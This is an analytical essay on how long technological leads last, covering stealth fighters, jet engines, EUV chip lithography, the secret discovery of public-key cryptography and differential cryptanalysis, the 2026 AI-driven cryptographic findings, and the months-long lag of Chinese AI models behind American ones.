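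By one count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component may interfere with another, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. With ten times as many parts, the number of pairs alone grows about a hundredfold. Software adds to the difficulty. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

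The tools and skills have also become more specialised. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce could switch from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within about a year. A modern car factory is of little use for making a stealth aircraft. Three screws less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil the aircraft's stealth, and Westwick adds that the radar-absorbent materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Lockheed and Northrop kept designers and production workers in the same building so that they could solve such problems together.

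Much of this knowledge is tacit, and no individual has more than a small part of it. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Gernot Zippe could rebuild the Soviet gas centrifuge from memory in Virginia, but no defector could do the same for the F-35. A country can even lose the ability to make a weapon it once built. American weapons makers had last made Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, in the 1980s. Most of the experienced staff had since left and the records were poor, so reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

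The number of parts is probably the weakest point in this argument. The B-29 had some 105,000 parts in the 1940s, far more than the Gillis' figures suggest, and Soviet engineers flew their copy less than two years after Stalin ordered it. Fine tolerances and software seem more important, because both are hard to work out by taking an aircraft apart.

### German battleships and Chinese fighters

To test their argument, Gilli and Gilli compare the J-20 with Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906. Its large guns and steam turbines made every older battleship obsolete. Britain had the world's strongest shipbuilding industry, while Germany had been building advanced warships for little more than a decade. Germany's naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had opposed bigger ships because of their cost and had obstructed German work on turbines.

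Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making good turbines without foreign help. Krupp's armour was better than Britain's to begin with, and Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit. The Gillis treat this as a sign of roughly equal technology, although visibility and training also affect hit rates.

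China's J-20 took about twenty years from the start of work to entry into service, as long as the F-22 had taken, even though China seemed to have a much easier task than Germany had a century earlier. China's economy grew by about 3,000 per cent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916. Chinese military spending rose about tenfold, and Chinese companies had foreign partners as well as stolen data. Gilli and Gilli still judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 because of its engines, its electronics and features that made it easier to detect, especially from the side and rear.

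They also calculate that each J-20 cost China only 14 to 20 per cent less than an F-22 cost the United States. But at the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, the saving is 16 to 30 per cent. These prices are rough estimates, and because Chinese wages are lower, the J-20 could be cheaper even if copying saved nothing. The equal development times are better evidence for their case.

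Germany was already an industrial leader in 1906, which seriously weakens the comparison with China. China in the 1990s could assemble modern aircraft from foreign parts, but its own designs came from Soviet aircraft of the 1950s and 1960s. The J-20 may have taken longer because China started further behind, rather than because weapons have become harder to copy. Japan is a useful check, since by the 1980s it had some of the world's best high-technology companies and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on, and cost at least twice as much. This supports the Gillis' view that weapons have become harder to copy, though Japan built so few F-2s that each was bound to be expensive.

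### The critics, and China since 2019

Gilli and Gilli cited Michael Horowitz, whose theory Brow used, among the scholars who thought military hardware was fairly easy to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019), and the Gillis replied. Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that the most common objection to their work was that a state with enough political will would find a way. He answered that some skills take many years to learn, however much a government wants them.

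The political scientist Robert Farley made a different objection, that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place might be worth little, because a small flaw can give a stealth aircraft away. That is true against the best American sensors, but a small flaw matters less against the weaker sensors of Taiwan or Vietnam.

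Chinese progress since 2019 fits the more careful version of the Gillis' thesis, that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying. They did not rule out China catching up, and Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might do so with time and effort. China spent two decades and a great deal of money before its first J-20 entered service.

But they also expected American superiority to last, and that part of the article has held up less well. When they wrote, the J-20 was not yet fully operational. China now has about 500, which suggests that its factories have acquired much of the production skill that the Gillis thought so hard to obtain. It is also flying new designs that it could not have copied from any American aircraft in service. However, the number of aircraft built is weak evidence of their quality, and the measurements that would settle that question, such as the J-20's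 actual cross-section, are secret in both countries.

Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force argues that China still misunderstands stealth. He says Chinese analysts credit American success to advanced technology, when it came from combining stealth with other aircraft, weapons and tactics (Military Times, *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*, 2026). Trimble's *U.S. Air Force Expert Challenges China's Stealth Strategy* reports that Ecklebe compares this to his own purchase of an expensive golf club to fix a bad swing. Britain's advantage in radar in 1940 also came from how it used the equipment. But China has not fought a war since 1979, so nobody can tell how well it would use its stealth aircraft.

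### Why the lead lasted so long

The J-20 came 34 years after the F-117. The F-117 was secret for the first five of those years, and China did not begin work on a stealth fighter until roughly ten years after that, in the late 1990s. China then took about twenty years to develop one.

Secrecy can fully explain at most the first five years of the lead. It hid how well stealth worked, but not the theory or the existence of the programme. Alan Brown, one of the F-117's engineers, said the aim was also to keep rivals from learning that anyone had solved the problem. The Soviet Union meanwhile kept investing in air defence. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed in 1987 that American bombers had already forced it to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on strategic air defences. After 1991, secrecy about coatings and production methods probably still slowed rivals, but by then they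 knew the effort was worthwhile.

The Soviet collapse explains much of the middle period. The Soviet Union was the only rival whose aircraft industry could have built a stealth fighter soon, and it had begun work on an advanced fighter, the MiG 1.44, in the 1980s. The money ran out, and the aircraft did not fly until 2000 and never entered service. Russia started again in 2002 with the aircraft that became the Su-57. If the Soviet Union had survived with its budget intact, the American lead might well have been a decade shorter.

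China's development most likely took twenty years because the work was technically difficult, but stealth was only part of the difficulty. Lockheed took seven and a half years to go from the contract for its prototype to an F-117 in service, helped by two decades of earlier American research on radar echoes. China's project was harder because it wanted a fast, agile fighter with advanced sensors as well as a small radar echo. It might have had a simple stealth bomber much sooner if it had wanted one.

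Cost helps explain why so few countries tried to build stealth aircraft. Britain, France and Germany all had capable aircraft industries, but none has put its own stealth fighter into service, and Britain and Germany chose to buy the American F-35. As American allies, they also had less need of their own. China could afford the expense by the 2010s, and its annual spending on military equipment has now overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. China spent some $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, yet three of the four J-20s at its main air show in 2018 flew with Russian engines.

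## Jet engines and chip-making machines: known products that are hard to reproduce

China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. China had been importing engines of the same family since the 1990s. Its engineers could take them apart and read the physics in textbooks, but they still struggled to make an engine as good. Similarly, only the Dutch company ASML has made commercially usable machines for printing the most advanced computer chips, even though it sells them to chipmakers in several countries and explains in public how they work.

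### Turbine blades

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, whose spinning blades drive the compressor. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust. In a modern fighter engine, the gas reaches the first turbine blades at roughly 1,600 to 1,700°C, which is above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloys (about 1,300 to 1,400°C). The spinning also pulls on each blade with a force of several tonnes.

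The blades survive partly because air flows through internal channels and out through tiny holes, covering the surface with a cooler film. A ceramic coating adds insulation. Each blade also has to be a single crystal of metal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals that slip past one another under heat and load, which would make the blade slowly stretch.

To make such a blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, moulds wax around it and covers the wax with more ceramic. Workers melt out the wax, pour in the alloy under vacuum and lower the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal hardens from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. The workers then dissolve the core, drill the holes and add the coating. If the core shifts slightly or the mould cools unevenly, the blade may have to be scrapped.

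A rival who cuts open a finished blade can measure its shape and analyse its alloy, but cannot tell from it how fast the mould left the furnace or which small faults are harmless. Foundries learn these things by making and testing thousands of blades. The blades must meet a very high standard. In The Diplomat, the Gillis point out that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, an air force making 10,000 flights a year would have about ten failures.

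Even a licence may not be enough to reproduce an advanced jet engine quickly. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union was producing copies of the British Nene jet engine within about 18 months. In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed a much more advanced fighter engine, the Spey, to China and helped it set up production. Chinese workers assembled a few within about four years, but China did not approve a version made entirely from Chinese parts until 2003. Some of that delay came from weak demand, because the aircraft that needed the engine was also late.

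### The WS-10 and the WS-15

China abandoned an earlier fighter engine at the start of the 1980s and reportedly began the WS-10 in 1986. It based the design on the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine whose core came from an American bomber engine. The American F110 fighter engine, which entered service in 1986, was derived from the same bomber engine. Chinese media counted 266 WS-10s built for the J-11 fighter between 2010 and 2012, so China was about 24 years behind in producing an engine of this class in quantity.

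Reliability took longer. Early WS-10s reportedly needed maintenance after about 30 hours, compared with 400 for the Russian equivalent. In 2011 the factories still struggled to keep quality consistent as output grew, and turbine blades were one of the main weak points. J-20s with Chinese engines flew at the Zhuhai air show in September 2021 (Yeo, 2021, *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet*), 35 years after the engine programme began.

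Engines for carrier aircraft were even harder to make, because they must withstand salt air and catapult launches. In December 2026, a J-15T carrier fighter already in service appeared at Zhuhai with a naval WS-10 engine, according to a report from Taiwan, 蕃新聞's *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026). Earlier J-15s mostly had Russian engines. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, found that the gap with foreign engines had started to narrow but that China still relied heavily on Russian imports.

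China began developing the WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, in the 1990s. It should let the aircraft cruise faster than sound without an afterburner, which adds thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, gives its target thrust as 40,000 pounds, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the most powerful WS-10s.

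Announcements about the WS-15 have come well before its use. Kadidal and Narayanan report in *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* that an official of China's state engine company declared it ready for mass production in March 2023. A prototype J-20 flew with two WS-15s that June. In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of another J-20A that seemed to have them. That aircraft was in the primer usually used on production or acceptance flights. Yet the two J-20As from a front-line unit that appeared at Zhuhai in December 2026 had WS-10s. Newdick thinks that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

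The American F119, which also lets the F-22 cruise supersonically, entered service with that aircraft in December 2005. If the WS-15 is not yet in service, China is at least 21 years behind on the engine, whereas the J-20 itself followed the F-22 by 12 years. How the two engines compare in durability is unknown outside the two air forces and their suppliers.

### How the most advanced chips are printed

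In lithography, chipmakers coat a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, and use chemicals to turn the pattern into part of a circuit. They repeat this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

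Light of that wavelength is hard to make and handle. An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating the tin to about 200,000°C and turning it into a gas-like plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines have lenses. The mirrors gather the light, bounce it off a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and shrink the image onto the wafer.

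Each mirror reflects at best about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections only about 3 per cent is left, so the machine needs a very powerful source to print wafers quickly. The mirrors must also be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies them to ASML, and each takes months to make.

### Why there is only one supplier

American national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s, with money from American chip companies. The US government allowed ASML to join but kept out the Japanese firm Nikon. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but it told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology was used to make commercial chips in 2019 (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, Daily Sabah, 2025). Its big customers Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC helped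 pay for the work, and ASML bought the Californian company that made its light sources.

The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV and gave up. They were experienced makers of lithography machines in an allied country, and no embargo cut them off from Western suppliers. Their withdrawal suggests that high costs, technical difficulty and having only a handful of possible buyers could produce a monopoly without export controls.

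China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The United States pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The United States expanded its controls in 2022, and Dutch controls later covered some of the better DUV machines too. Chinese chipmakers can still print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. But Liu (2026) argues in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that there is a limit to how far they can advance with older equipment.

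### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Its main sources were two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and Chinese authorities did not comment. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

Former ASML engineers working under false names built the machine. China had begun recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose Chinese research team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates took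 components apart and put them back together while cameras filmed their desks, and those who succeeded got a bonus.

The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype showed that China had got further than many analysts expected, but it had not yet made any chips. Some commentators therefore went too far when they took the news as proof that containment had collapsed. Al Habtoor Research Centre, for instance, wrote that it dismantled the assumption that China would stay behind a technological barrier.

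By late 2026 there was still no public sign that the machine had produced a chip. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, which it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines needed a source of about 250 watts.

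Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. The 2030 target is more optimistic, but it is for a prototype that prints a working chip, which is much easier to achieve than a machine a factory can run all year.

| Milestone | First holder | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine of the WS-10's class in quantity | United States, 1986 | About 2010 | About 24 years |
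| Engine for supersonic cruise in service | United States, 2005 | Unclear in December 2026 | Probably 21 years or more |
| Working EUV prototype | ASML, 2001 | Early 2025 | About 24 years |
| Commercial chips from its own EUV machines | ASML's customers, 2019 | Not yet | At least 7 years |

### Secrets, suppliers and practice

Secrecy protected how companies made these products much more than the products themselves. Engine makers do not publish their casting methods, and ASML gives only selected employees access to its EUV knowledge. This must have slowed China. But ASML's secrets were not safe once staff retired or left, because European privacy law limits how far the company can track former employees. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

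Tacit knowledge mattered more than documents. Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans. But the prototype still lagged, mainly because the project could not get optics like those from Zeiss. The veterans could not fill this gap because ASML had bought its mirrors from Zeiss rather than making them. When a technology depends on several companies' separate skills, hiring people from one of them solves only part of the problem.

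The bigger obstacle seems to be suppliers in lithography and accumulated practice in engines. China could buy complete Russian engines but still needed decades to make its own well. Lewis, an American technology analyst, told a congressional commission in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) that Western aircraft companies that opened joint factories in China had taught workers how accurately to machine parts and how good a weld had to be. Even so, he said, China was still struggling with jet engines.

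### Do export controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls push a rival into building the industry it lacks. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on a domestic one. But if it fears losing access to ASML's machines, it has to help local suppliers improve. Huawei now finances Chinese lithography companies and gets chipmakers to try their tools, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The timing also fits the critics' argument, since China's recruitment drive began in 2019, the year Washington restricted sales to Huawei.

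In July 2026 a Reuters source said that a state-owned Shanghai company had begun mass-producing advanced DUV machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The plan was to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026), and the Chinese machines still needed testing. China's flagship DUV machine reportedly contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China has therefore begun to replace foreign technology with its own, but it may not have got very far with the lenses, the most difficult component.

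People inside the Chinese EUV effort told Reuters that the controls had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They could have been making excuses for delays, but their claim contradicts the official message. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are futile and should be lifted. Chinese announcements are therefore poor evidence that controls have backfired.

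China's engine programme shows that a state may seek independence even when it can buy what it needs. Russia kept selling it engines, but China worried about depending on Russian parts and disliked the after-sales service. It also wanted to export fighters without needing Moscow's permission. Lewis adds that trade can strengthen a rival, since Western arms embargoes did nothing to stop the joint factories from passing on skills. Without export controls, China might have tried less hard to make its own lithography machines, but its engineers would also have had working ones to learn from.

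Economic theory does not yet settle the question. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leading country that can share a technology with a weaker one. Sharing raises the weaker country's output, part of which the leader could win in a conflict, but it also leads both countries to spend more on arms. The leader is more likely to refuse when the technology gap is wide, conflict is likely and the weaker country could make only limited use of the technology. The weaker country may then stay in a "low-technology trap". Patent data from 1995 to 2018 fit the prediction that transfers become rarer under these conditions. But the model covers only one period and does not let the weaker country invest in inventing a substitute, which is the response that critics of controls expect.

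The disagreement is partly about whether the controls are meant to stop China from using EUV machines or from making them. SMIC had already ordered one, so without the controls China would probably have been using them by about 2020. If China's own machines are ready for production in the early 2030s, it will have gone without EUV for a decade or more, even if the controls sped up their development. After that, the US and Dutch governments could no longer cut off its supply.

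## Secret cryptography and its rediscovery by outsiders

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, needs almost no specialized equipment, unlike China's lithography project, which needed mirrors that only one company could make. A new method may fit on two pages, and anyone who thinks of it can use it with an ordinary computer. One important secret lasted about three years and another sixteen, although secrets in cryptography should spread fastest if a technology's exclusivity depends on factories and materials.

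### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, which a courier might carry. A network of 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys if every pair had its own. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each user two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

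The best-known version is RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It works like this with very small numbers:

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. She picks a public number, 3, and finds a private number, 7, so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
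4. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
5. A sender whose message is the number 4 calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
6. The recipient calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private number from that. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and no published method can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

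### The same discovery twice

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces of the 1960s struggled to manage their vast quantities of keys, but everyone, including him, thought secure communication obviously needed a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author suggested that the recipient of a call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The recipient needed no key because he took part in disguising the message. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it could in principle.

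He set out the proof in a secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. The report gave no practical method, and Ellis admitted that his number theory was too weak to find one. His colleague Clifford Cocks presented one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). It was essentially RSA, except that the product of the primes also served as the public number. (In the example above, the sender would calculate 4³³ and happen to get 31 again.) Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, described a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), which required three transmissions for each message. He later found a simpler way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

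Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, knew nothing of this. They had the general idea in a draft by February 1976 and presented it at a computer conference in June. In November they published a practical way to agree on keys that was almost identical to Williamson's. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman issued their method as an MIT memo on 4 April 1977.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Lag |
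|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public keys | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |

The last lag is a range because Williamson wrote his method down long after he thought of it. All three lags are upper limits on how long Britain and its allies had the ideas to themselves. Publication made the ideas available to every country, but others, such as Soviet cryptographers, could have found them earlier and kept them secret.

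The outsiders took ten months to get from the general idea to RSA, while GCHQ had taken three years and ten months. Luck may explain some of the difference, but secrecy probably slowed GCHQ as well as its rivals. Ellis could show the problem only to colleagues with clearance, while Diffie and Hellman had published it for any mathematician to read.

GCHQ also got little from its lead. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson explained that he had delayed writing partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, as he could not prove his method secure. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that the British did not see the invention as a solution to managing keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. He seems to be right about signatures, since Ellis does not claim in his history that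 GCHQ thought of them. But his point about keys is hard to accept, because Ellis started from the difficulty of managing them.

The British also underestimated the competition. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an account from the US National Security Agency's (NSA) history centre, Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme practical. They made it practical about a month later. On 15 October, an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

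GCHQ nevertheless said nothing in public until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report and a month after his death. The American cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list about Ellis's history on 16 December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997). Arenth's memorandum had already referred to Williamson's 1974 paper, and Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. This evidence makes GCHQ's claim to have been first more credible, even though the claim came two decades late.

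### A secret that lasted sixteen years

In May 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards invited proposals for a cipher to protect computer data. According to a Senate Intelligence Committee report, few people responded and the bureau had to ask again in August 1974. The bureau also asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidate cipher. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design.

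One of the designers, Coppersmith (1994), gave those reasons seventeen years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He writes that by 1974 the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general technique for breaking ciphers, and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that explaining the design would reveal the technique and reduce the United States' advantage over other countries. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA learned of the technique.

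Some of the ideas appeared in open work by Bert den Boer in 1988. Sean Murphy published the technique in 1990, followed by several papers from Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988. The lag was therefore about 14 years to the start of the rediscovery, or 16 to publication. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change they made to DES weakened it, which led outsiders to suspect that its designers had already known about the technique.

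Neither this secret nor the one at GCHQ seems to have leaked, so leaks do not explain why this one lasted so much longer. At IBM, a private company, the ten developers Coppersmith names and several consultants kept quiet for well over a decade.

A shortage of outside researchers cannot be the whole explanation, because outsiders discovered public-key cryptography when there were even fewer of them. Demand explains more. Users of growing computer networks needed a way to exchange keys with strangers, so Diffie and Hellman were working on a problem that other people wanted solved. Few outsiders had a comparable reason to study how to break ciphers, as the poor response in 1973 suggests.

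DES itself probably helped to hide the technique. It was the obvious cipher for academics to study, but IBM had strengthened it against this approach, so anyone who tried something similar on it would have got discouraging results. Den Boer and Murphy were both working on FEAL, a much more vulnerable cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Outsiders might have found the technique sooner if DES had been weaker.

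The publications also differed in how much they helped outsiders. Diffie and Hellman had told their readers what was missing, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied it. Readers of the DES standard could examine every detail of the cipher without learning what attack it was meant to resist. They worked out several of the design rules but for years did not see their purpose. The secrecy also led many people to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES.

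Selection bias applies here too, so three and sixteen years may not be typical.

### The failure of export controls

After 1977 the United States could no longer keep public-key cryptography secret, but it could still try to restrict its use. NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned in 1979 that better commercial products would make the agency's eavesdropping harder and that its technical advantage would erode. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values.

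Encryption software was very hard to stop at a border. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that brought public-key encryption to home computers, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. US export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 his company exported the program's code on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

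Cheaper computing made the controls harder to sustain. In 1974 IBM limited the size of the tables in DES so that the cipher would fit on a single chip, and two years later Williamson was still looking for ways to make GCHQ's equipment cheaper and faster. By the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could do these calculations. The same progress made it easier to break the weak keys that the government allowed companies to export. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 56-bit DES key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, but in 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

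The US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. The controls had delayed the use of strong encryption abroad but had not kept the knowledge from anyone. For several years, the standard versions of American web browsers sold abroad had weak encryption. The controls also did some lasting damage at home, since researchers discovered in 2015 that many websites still accepted the weakened export versions, which put their users at risk.

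### The AI findings of 2026

In 2026 the US government again tried to restrict cryptographic knowledge, this time at the companies whose AI systems were producing it. Some early results were public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

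VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

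On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

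Accounts of the NSA's response differ. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused their code-breaking research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. Reuters' unnamed sources say the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for this work and demand the first look at significant results. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said such decisions rightly belong to the government.

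The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and a company cannot lose results it has not produced. But a pause does not prevent rediscovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries would continue theirs.

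IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for some sixteen years, so the security expert Christopher Soghoian overstates the history when he says in Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But hardly anyone was looking for such a technique then, and nobody outside knew that there was anything to find. Now every capable laboratory knows that AI can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and that the post-quantum standards are a less promising place to look. The government could hardly have avoided revealing this, because it had to give people a reason to replace their encryption.

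The statement dates the two companies' discoveries only to "recent months" and does not specify how far apart they were or whether both companies found the same weaknesses. Even a very short interval would be limited evidence about foreign laboratories, because the two companies recruit from the same pool of people and use similar methods. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. He also reports doubts about the proposed clearances, which would probably shut foreign employees out of the research, including work they had written themselves.

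Soghoian also objects that the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so outsiders cannot tell which aim is guiding it. DES is a precedent, because the agency advised on a cipher that was strong against differential cryptanalysis while the technique remained secret, partly to preserve an American advantage over other countries' ciphers.

This time the secret may not need to last long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and a weakness in the old methods will matter less as other organisations follow. A lag of two or three years would have been a poor result for the atomic bomb, but here it could give defenders much of the time they need. Messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored would remain exposed, because new encryption cannot be applied to those copies.

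## How long leads in advanced AI have lasted

By most measurements, the best Chinese AI models were three to eight months behind the best American ones in 2025 and 2026. The American lead in the atomic bomb lasted roughly ten times as long, and the lead in stealth aircraft lasted even longer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers use their strongest models over the internet but don't release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model. Chinese followers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make many of their models open-weight, which means anyone may download the weights. Some researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and others measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two lags are similar because the best open-weight models have nearly always been Chinese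 since the second half of 2024.

### From test scores to months

Researchers measure a lead in AI by giving models the same sets of questions and tasks, called benchmarks, and checking how long ago a leading model did as well as the follower does now. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models were three months behind the leading models on average. It puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

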